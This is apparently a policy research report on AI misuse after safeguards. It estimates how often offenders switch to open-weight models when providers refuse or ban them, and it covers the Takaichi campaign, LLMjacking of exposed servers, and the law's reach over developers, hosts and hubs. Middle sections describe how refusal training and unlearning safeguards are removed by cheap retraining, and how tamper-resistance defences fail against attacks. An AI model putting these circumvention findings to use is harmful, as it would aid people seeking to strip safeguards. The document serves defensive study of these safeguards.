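Other forum evidence suggests that safeguards do push some criminals away from closed models. The security company ReliaQuest found criminals routinely complaining about the restrictions on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. IT Brief UK reports that one called GPT models "unusable for a long time now", and that preferences are shifting towards open-weight models such as Qwen and Mistral. Criminals accepted that these might be less capable than the best closed models.

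This is compatible with BI.ZONE's findings. People complain about restrictions because they want to keep using the restricted model, and some eventually leave. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint found criminals privately running models without safeguards, and that much of the tooling had disappeared from public view. Forum research will therefore tend to miss the people who have switched most completely.

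The clearest recorded case of an operation continuing after a refusal comes from OpenAI's February 2026 report. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports from this user mentioned 300 operators in one province and experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models on local machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm those claims.

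The refusal seems to have prevented very little, but the case doesn't prove that an open-weight model did the work instead, because the operation had hundreds of staff and someone could have finished the plan by hand. OpenAI found almost no evidence that the campaign achieved anything. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most successful meme on one art-sharing site had 108. The user also came back to ChatGPT for editing, so even an operation with its own models found a closed one useful for some of the work.

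In June 2026 the security company Sysdig watched someone use an open-weight model to drive an automated hacking program. According to Michael Clark's *LLMjacking evolved* (2026), the operator had found a model server that its owner, like many others, had left open to the internet, and used it without permission. The program sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could see how it worked. It requested at least seven models by name, including three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and four open-weight models, one of which was a version of Llama with its safeguards removed.

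Clark infers that the operator built the program to work with any model and pointed it at the free server to avoid paying for a commercial API. If so, the operator switched because of the price. Stricter rules for OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't have caused the switch, and they would have had almost no effect on someone who could change models by editing a setting. Every target was a private practice system, and Clark couldn't tell whether the operator meant to attack real victims. Zenity Labs also caught people misusing exposed servers and blocked one attempt against a real target.

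Sexual images are the older and clearer case. The obstacles that keep a hacker on Claude hardly exist here, because the open image models that Kapoor and colleagues studied need little hardware or skill, and the best model offers little advantage. Someone who wants sexual images of children also has reason to avoid any service that keeps records, since making or possessing such images is a serious crime in most countries. Many such offenders probably never start with a commercial provider, which would make *a* very low for this crime. For those who do, *d* is probably close to 1.

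### How likely different offenders are to switch

These cases involve very different people, so a single value of *d* for all misuse would be misleading. The table gives separate ranges for four kinds of offender who want text or code. These ranges are judgements based on the evidence above, and they apply to the first year after the rules take effect, with models like those of late 2026. The middle column assumes the rules cover only closed models, so a misuser can switch to a host that serves open-weight models without filters. The last column assumes the rules also cover every host, so a misuser can only self-host or use other people's exposed servers.

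| Offender | *d* if rules cover closed models only | *d* if rules cover every host too |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | 20–50% | 5–20% |
| Organised criminal group | 50–90% | 30–70% |
| State agency | 80–100% | 70–100% |
| Lone extremist | 20–80% | 10–60% |

Opportunists have little skill or patience. The security company Sophos found that people on criminal forums who were interested in buying AI access often had to ask each other for help with basic setup. Few of them would learn to run a model, but many could use a website, which is why their range changes so much when hosts are included. Chat apps are also easy to use. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where users only need to know how to send a message. If such services became more common, the opportunists' figure would rise quickly.

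Organised criminals can hire people with the skills they lack. The Cambodian scam had separate departments for finding victims, receiving them and supervising the work, and somebody there had already connected software to an API. Switching that software to an open-weight model on a rented server would take modest work. The lower end of the range for *d* allows for groups that find it easier to buy stolen accounts or go back to writing their own messages. The open-weight model is about as good for fraud, so the result depends heavily on *d*. With *a* at 0.6, *b* at 0.7 and *e* at 1, rules that cover every host would reduce the harm from organised fraud by 29% if *d* were 30%, but by only 13% if it were 70%. For opportunists, the same calculation gives a reduction of 34–40%.

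A state agency can switch to open models almost whenever it likes, and Chinese agencies have capable domestic models to switch to. Against state agencies, rules for providers are more useful for exposing operations than for preventing them. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi, and about many other operations, because a user kept pasting internal reports into ChatGPT. If an agency moved all of its work onto its own machines, providers would no longer see such reports.

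The range for lone extremists is little better than a guess because there are few cases to learn from. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* therefore relies on predictions and hypothetical scenarios. Most lone extremists probably have no more technical skill than an opportunist, but they may be willing to spend months on a plan. The average extremist is a poor guide to the dangerous ones, because those with enough skill to carry out a serious attack are also the most able to run an open model.

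The same problem affects every group, because *d* is weighted by harm. Suppose a provider bans 100 fraudsters, ten of whom run large operations that cause half of the losses. If 80% of those ten switch and 20% of the others do, the 26 people who switch caused half of the losses. A survey that counted people would put *d* at 26% when it should be 50%.

### Following people after a ban

Researchers could narrow these ranges by finding out what banned users do next. They could start with the 832 accounts in Anthropic's analysis of users it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

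For each account, Anthropic would record the apparent type of offender and any traces the person had left elsewhere, such as web addresses, malicious files or cryptocurrency wallets. Other providers and security companies would look for those traces over the following year. They would note whether the person had stopped, returned to Claude under another name, moved to a different commercial service, started running a model privately or carried on without AI. Estimates of the damage before and after the ban would help show *e* as well as *d*. OpenAI did this kind of tracing on a small scale in the Takaichi case, when it took an unusual hashtag from the user's report and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot.

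Some offenders would have quit anyway, so a study of bans also needs people who weren't banned. Anthropic could compare accounts that barely met its standard for a ban with accounts that barely missed it. If 40% of the banned group and 25% of the other group stopped offending within six months, the ban would account for only 15 of the 40 percentage points.

Users who cannot be traced are a harder problem. Suppose investigators traced a quarter of the 832 accounts, or 208, and found that half of those users had switched to open-weight models. The standard margin of error would be about seven percentage points, but it would not account for the 624 untraced users, who might all have given up or might all be secretly running models at home. The share of all 832 who switched could therefore be anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5%.

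Police could reduce that uncertainty with evidence from seized computers, which may show what models an offender downloaded and when. Downloads that began in the week after a ban would be good evidence that the ban led the offender to switch. Prompt records like those Talos collected would also help, if researchers could collect them from programs that run models locally.

Researchers could also look for switching without tracking individuals, by using decoy servers. Security companies already run or monitor such servers, which attackers mistake for carelessly secured machines. When a large provider starts blocking a particular kind of request, these companies could check whether similar requests to the decoys increase over the next few weeks. The decoys would miss anyone using their own hardware, but researchers could repeat the comparison each time a provider changed its filters. They would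 need to repeat it because altered models became much easier to make in November 2025, so any earlier measurement would already be out of date.

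## Whether safeguards can be built into the weights

In the earlier calculation, rules for commercial providers reduced harm by only 6% when nearly everyone they blocked moved to a model almost as good. If that model had allowed people to do only 30% of the original harm (an *e* of 0.3), the same rules would have reduced harm by 31%. Safeguards that still worked after a model was downloaded could lower *e*, and they would also hinder people who had never used a commercial provider.

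Refusal training can't build a lasting safeguard into the weights, because people can undo it quickly and cheaply. In tests with the AI safety group Alice, the Financial Times stripped the protections from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Researchers have therefore tried to control what a model knows as well as what it will answer.

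### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when it is trained to predict a large collection of text. Data filtering removes dangerous material from that collection, so an attacker has to teach the model the missing material instead of just removing its refusals.

The best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from the full data and the others from filtered versions. To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list technical terms from about 24,000 biology documents. They then flagged every document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the main collection. The strictest filter removed everything flagged. A gentler one used a second program to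 check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and cleared nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about subjects related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

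O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training.

Removing whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, so an article about farming that mentions salmonella would lose only the medical words. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the equivalent fraction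 was only about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on questions from two medical exams. It lost a little ability in biology, and the researchers detected no loss in other subjects.

Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models got larger. That is encouraging, because the largest model in either experiment was about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.

### The price of putting the knowledge back

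A training run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs $50, according to an estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, also ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use these models to predict what a mutation will do, and someone could misuse them to help design a more dangerous virus. Developers already filter the training data for some biological models. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and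 the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out many viral proteins.

The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. In the two largest sizes, leaving these proteins out made predictions about viral mutations clearly worse and left predictions about other proteins almost unchanged. Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability, for at most $80 of computing.

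The cost rose roughly in proportion to model size between the two largest models. If that trend continued up to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, restoring the knowledge would cost about $44,000 to $74,000. This estimate is very crude because it extends the trend nearly a thousandfold and applies results for proteins to a language model. That price would deter an opportunist, unless a state agency or a large criminal group paid it and shared the result.

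Attackers may find good training text harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though the material was fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous text might require experts whom few attackers could recruit. This obstacle hardly exists for protein models, because most viral sequences are public.

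### When the user supplies the knowledge

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such text itself.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person could find the same information by searching. But experts are better than novices at finding and using technical papers, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models. A model without knowledge of virology might fail to identify the paper it needs. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Filtering probably helps most with knowledge that is scattered or hard to find, and least with short pieces of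 information the attacker already has.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering suits knowledge that consists of precise facts found in a small part of the training data, as much of the biology relevant to weapons does. A model can write good English and solve equations without being trained on papers about the genetics of a particular virus. A developer can therefore remove those papers without making the model much less useful to most customers, though virologists and vaccine developers would lose more.

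Hacking depends much more on general skill. To find a flaw in a browser, a model has to read code, work out what it does and keep testing ideas until one works. A programmer fixing the same browser needs the same abilities. A developer could filter tutorials on breaking into computers from the training data, but could hardly filter out programming. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem. OpenAI found that when gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, it was usually because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too early. Fixing those weaknesses to make a better programming assistant also makes the model better at hacking.

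Filtering training data also does little to prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Models trained on data without toxic text can still produce insults, and they are sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could leave a model "naive" about malicious requests.

Rathi and Radford trained their filtered and unfiltered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered the rest. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also worse at telling one field of medicine from another. A developer could therefore probably teach a filtered model to refuse everything about a missing subject, but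 would struggle to make it answer the harmless questions about that subject.

### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who filters badly may have to pay to repeat the whole training run. Unlearning methods instead try to remove knowledge from a finished model. RMU, one of the most widely tested, changes the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal signals, while the signals for other text stay mostly unchanged. Circuit breaking is similar, but pushes the signals for the unwanted subject away from their original pattern.

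These methods seem effective until someone retrains the model. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, RMU at first damaged medical ability far more than filtering did. But the largest RMU model recovered with a thirteenth of the medical text that the token-filtered model needed, and most of the improvement came almost immediately. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking soon failed even when they retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same articles. A company adapting a circuit-broken model for its own use could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

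Unlearning probably blocks the use of knowledge without erasing it, so further training only has to remove the block, which takes much less work than learning a subject from scratch.

Circuit breaking did better than filtering in one respect, since it stopped models from using a biology abstract in the prompt. Models with both safeguards resisted the widest range of attacks. But when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained the models and supplied the abstracts, every combination of safeguards failed.

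The researchers also tried teaching models false biology. They had Claude insert errors into the roughly 24,000 biology documents from which the filter's list of terms was drawn, and mixed the altered versions into the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subjects. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well on the tests.

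In a newer approach, the developer confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small part of the model during training, then deletes that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run can then produce two models, one for the public and one with the full knowledge for trusted users. This could appeal to a company that sells to pharmaceutical laboratories and also publishes weights. However, the published experiments they cite used models with at most 5 billion parameters.

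### Training a model to resist alteration

In 2024 several groups tried to make safeguards hard to remove by simulating attacks during training. In TAR, published that year by Tamirisa and colleagues, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining the model, then adjusts the weights to make that retraining less effective. The developers of such defences often reported that their models withstood retraining on thousands of harmful examples.

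Those results did not hold up well. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the defences, even the best lasted only several hundred steps. Defences that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate to use, and because two earlier evaluations had found that it resisted retraining poorly and damaged unrelated abilities.

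A defence trained against one kind of attack can also fail against another. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and a similar method, SEAM, with attacks that involve no retraining. Harmful requests to the defended models succeeded less than 10% of the time before these attacks and between 16% and 97% of the time after them. The paper's improved defence reduced the success rates, but not to their original levels.

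Researchers also disagree about how to measure resistance to tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation in the field. It offers a common set of nine attacks and tests 21 open-weight models against them. Until developers use a shared test like this, a model may seem to resist tampering only because its developer chose weak attacks.

Safeguards seem harder to remove if developers start building them in during pretraining. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a small model that had different safety measures in pretraining. Versions that relied on a single measure lost their refusals most easily. A version that combined filtering, rewritten documents, warning labels and examples of refusals kept most of its refusals. The test used only 100 prompts and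 one kind of attack.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the filtered-out documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need for each model to match an unfiltered one. The table gives their results for models of about 1 billion parameters.

| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering alone |
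|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents and training in reverse | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

The advantage of training in reverse grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters to twentyfold at 1 billion. The method had almost no effect on general ability, and it damaged knowledge of biology less than RMU did. But 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 17 novels, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, so a very weak defence can still be weak after a twentyfold improvement. These figures can't be compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and measured how well the models predicted medical text.

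### Testing the worst case before release

If attackers can always alter a model, its developer can still test what the altered version could do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The team first trained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost nothing. They then made one version as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another as good as possible at hacking.

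According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI examined whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The company's safety advisers concluded that even the versions altered for this test fell short of High.

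The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below o3 on every internal biology test but one, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had rated o3, a closed model of its own, below High. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The hacking version was trained on 264 puzzles and barely improved. No model, including o3, could break into the simulated networks without hints.

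This was a much more realistic test than counting how often the released model refuses. It could still have missed something, because the team had a limited range of training material and did not train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The team also did not train rival models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

The findings on hacking are out of date, because extra training in hacking added little to gpt-oss in 2025 but worked well for GLM-5.3 a year later. A worst-case test applies only to the model tested and the training methods of the time, but the weights stay available to attackers, who will have better methods later.

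Wallace and colleagues also found that a mild form of filtering made no visible difference. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this filtering. The obvious difference from *Deep Ignorance* is that O'Brien and colleagues removed every document they flagged, while OpenAI left in about half of the text from those datasets. A developer's statement that it filters its training data is therefore not enough to show whether the safeguard is strong or has almost no effect.

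### Who uses these methods

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different developer. Six reports, from Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, IBM and Microsoft, mentioned choosing training data for safety. Alibaba and Google wrote no more than three sentences about it, and some of the others described later stages of training rather than pretraining. DeepSeek, Z.AI, LG and the makers of LLaDA didn't mention it. No report mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI had published tests of what an attacker could do by altering its model. Developers may take safety measures they don't report, but outsiders can't verify them.

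The UK AI Security Institute rates data filtering as one of the two most important safeguards for open-weight models. The other is an audit in which testers have full access to the model and can alter it as an attacker would. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training, so computing costs don't explain why developers neglect it. But a developer risks removing useful text and may not discover the mistake until an expensive training run is over.

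Developers also gain little from taking that risk. If filtering prevents an attack, the people it protects will never know. Customers who choose models by price and test scores have no reason to reward filtering, and those who work in biology may prefer a competitor's unfiltered model. Even a developer who cares only about safety may doubt that filtering is worthwhile if a similar model with the filtered knowledge is already online. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of OpenAI's tests, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests.

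Some developers have reasons to build safeguards into their models' weights. A company that also sells closed models can use the same filtered data for both, and one that fears a ban on open weights may want evidence that its releases are safe. According to a person close to Meta quoted by the Financial Times, the company says it won't publish a model that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards, so better safeguards would let it publish more. Several proposals for governing releases would give developers a stronger reason by requiring worst-case tests.

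The weakest-link argument applies to filtering too, so the choices of the leading Chinese developers matter most. Z.AI reported no safety filtering for GLM-4.5, its 2025 model in the survey. It has since co-written the Tse et al. framework, which describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available.

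## Which actors the law can reach

Developers have little commercial reason to filter dangerous knowledge out of their training data or to test what an altered copy of a model could do. A government could require both, but only of developers within its reach. It could also regulate other organizations involved between training and misuse: chip sellers, the hubs that distribute the weights, the hosts that run them, the businesses that build products on them, and the banks or DNA suppliers that an attacker has to get past.

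### Chips

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented them abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China and Russia must now identify their end users. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

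Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has said Moonshot used chips in Thailand. If the rule leaves Chinese developers with less computing power, it could lengthen the frontier lag and so lower *e* for anyone who switches to their models. The rule can't affect Kimi K3 or any other model people have already downloaded.

Chip controls may not reduce the number of open-weight releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes China's support for open weights as partly a hedge against American restrictions on computing power. A developer without enough chips to serve foreign customers can publish its weights and let foreign hosts supply the hardware. Chip controls could therefore make Chinese models weaker and give their developers more reason to publish them.

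The law does less to restrict people who rent chips to run a model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made cloud companies monitor their customers' AI development, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. The rule wouldn't have applied to an American who rented two servers for an afternoon to run a stolen model.

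### What Europe requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including by publishing the weights for download. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases the model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties.

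That exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. The developer must then also test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would not reach copies already downloaded.

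A common estimate of the computing used in pretraining is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. Most large open-weight models use only a small part of their weights for any one token. The table uses developers' published figures except for K3, where it assumes that the model uses the same 3.2% of its weights per token as Kimi K2 and trained on 30 trillion tokens.

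| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Calculations | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K3 (assumed) | 90 billion | 30 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

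Later stages of training add to these totals, and developers rarely publish how much. Even so, K3's pretraining alone would reach 10²⁶ only if the model used about 560 billion weights per token, a fifth of its total.

K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption even if it were below the European threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require separate commercial agreements for particular uses, and K3's licence requires large hosts to sign one.

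Of the four best-known developers of open-weight models, Mistral is the easiest for the EU to reach because it is French. It signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused. Meta's licence for Llama 4 also did not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models. The EU can legally impose duties on Moonshot and DeepSeek, but it has much less leverage over companies with few European assets or customers.

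The Act largely does not cover people who modify models. Under the guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

### What American states require

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day and will require annual outside audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

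Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the California and New York laws use revenue only to define a "large" frontier developer. In California, a smaller company that trains a big enough model still has to publish a report about it and tell the state about critical incidents.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights. The law doesn't forbid publication, but California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety policy. If Meta's policy ruled out releasing a model with catastrophic risks and Meta released one anyway, the state could fine the company. The fine would be trivial for Meta, but the bad publicity might do more harm.

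The thresholds produce quite different results for the four developers. The California estimates are judgements, because the companies don't publish all the necessary figures.

| Developer | EU AI Act | Full duties under California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Covered for models offered in the EU | Revenue far above the threshold, so covered once a model passes 10²⁶ |
| Mistral | Covered | Probably not in 2026, because its 2025 revenue was too low |
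| Moonshot | Covered, probably including the systemic-risk duties for K3 | Probably not, on both computing and revenue |
| DeepSeek | Covered, with lighter duties for V3 | Probably not, on both computing and revenue |

Moonshot's position could change as its revenue grows and it trains larger models. A low training budget is also weak evidence that a model is safe, since K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on some hacking tests.

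SB 53 also leaves a gap because it covers developers but not companies that only host their models. A company that runs K3 for customers didn't train it, so it has no duties for that model. If Moonshot falls below the thresholds, an American can use K3 through an American host without either Moonshot or the host having any duty under the law. California's legislators could close this gap, because the host has staff, customers and money in the United States.

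### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 members of Congress circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have applied to frontier developers with revenue above $50 million. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it could have overridden the three state laws. On 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced K3, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's frontier-model provisions as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. One supporter, quoted by Capitol Releases, praised the bill's reliance on competing independent verifiers.

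By December there were two other major proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three has passed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws.

For open weights, the timing of the government's decision matters most. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is the only time a refusal can keep the weights private. A power to block a model after release would still work on American hosts, but not on copies that people run themselves.

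The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. That could give an American company a reason to test a model thoroughly before publishing its weights. But courts would have to decide who is responsible when someone else has retrained the model, and an injured American would struggle to collect damages from a developer in Beijing.

The White House's voluntary August framework does not fill the gap, because it explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

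### Why export rules exempt published weights

American export rules generally don't cover technology and software that anyone can obtain freely. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models, but the control excluded published weights, as Gomes points out. An American company would have needed a licence to send covered weights privately to a laboratory in Beijing, but not to publish the same weights for anyone to download.

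The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. This follows the logic of marginal risk, since controlling a closed model achieves little if people can download a better one. Each stronger open release would therefore have removed some closed models from the controls.

In May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Commerce has since used export powers against particular closed models, such as Anthropic's in June 2026. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right points in the chain.

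Congress has considered controlling publication directly. The ENFORCE Act, proposed in 2024, could effectively have stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models, according to Just Security. It would not have reached Chinese developers. A bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have banned the import and export of AI models, including open ones, between the United States and China, Just Security reported. That ban would have been much harder to enforce because it would have covered every American who downloads a Chinese model.

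### What Beijing can do

The Chinese government can order Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI not to publish a model. In early July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and that the options included barring public release (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). Nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping gave a speech encouraging open source but also calling for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure.

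*Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that the export controls China proposed on 16 October would cover the weights and source code of large models above a performance threshold. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster described three possible tests: more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the second test. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) adds that models trained on what China classes as "core data" couldn't leave the country at all.

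Companies already have to register some exports while the ministries prepare the final list. The same account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Beijing can therefore make developers ask for permission before they publish, although it has been approving requests quickly.

The draft would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Yet the registration process did not prevent Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

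Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. The releases since October are a reason to be cautious about that reading. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but releases have continued.

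Beijing also has different priorities from a foreign safety regulator. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) emphasises keeping core technologies in the country. A government with that aim might block a harmless model that contains sensitive Chinese data and approve one that helps foreigners break into networks outside China. The draft's provisions on malicious software suggest some shared interests, but Washington and Brussels can't rely on Beijing to block the same models they would.

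### Hubs and the persistence of copies

The law can reach a hub more easily than its users. Hugging Face is an American company, so Congress or a state could require it to check uploads or remove models that meet a legal definition of dangerous. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many civil claims over material that users upload, but not from federal criminal law or copyright claims.

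In 2023, Meta offered the weights of the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody shared them through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites, but copies continued to circulate because no central server held them.

A hub can block exact copies by checking each file's digital fingerprint against a blocklist. Compressing or slightly retraining a model changes the fingerprint, so the hub would also need to examine model descriptions, test behaviour or compare weights. Users could still turn to other sites such as ModelScope, which belongs to Alibaba and is beyond the practical reach of most American takedown orders.

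Takedowns can still hinder people who look for an altered model in the most obvious place. A few accounts made most of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face, so removing those accounts could make many ready-to-run versions harder to find. A competent criminal who had already saved a copy could still use it.

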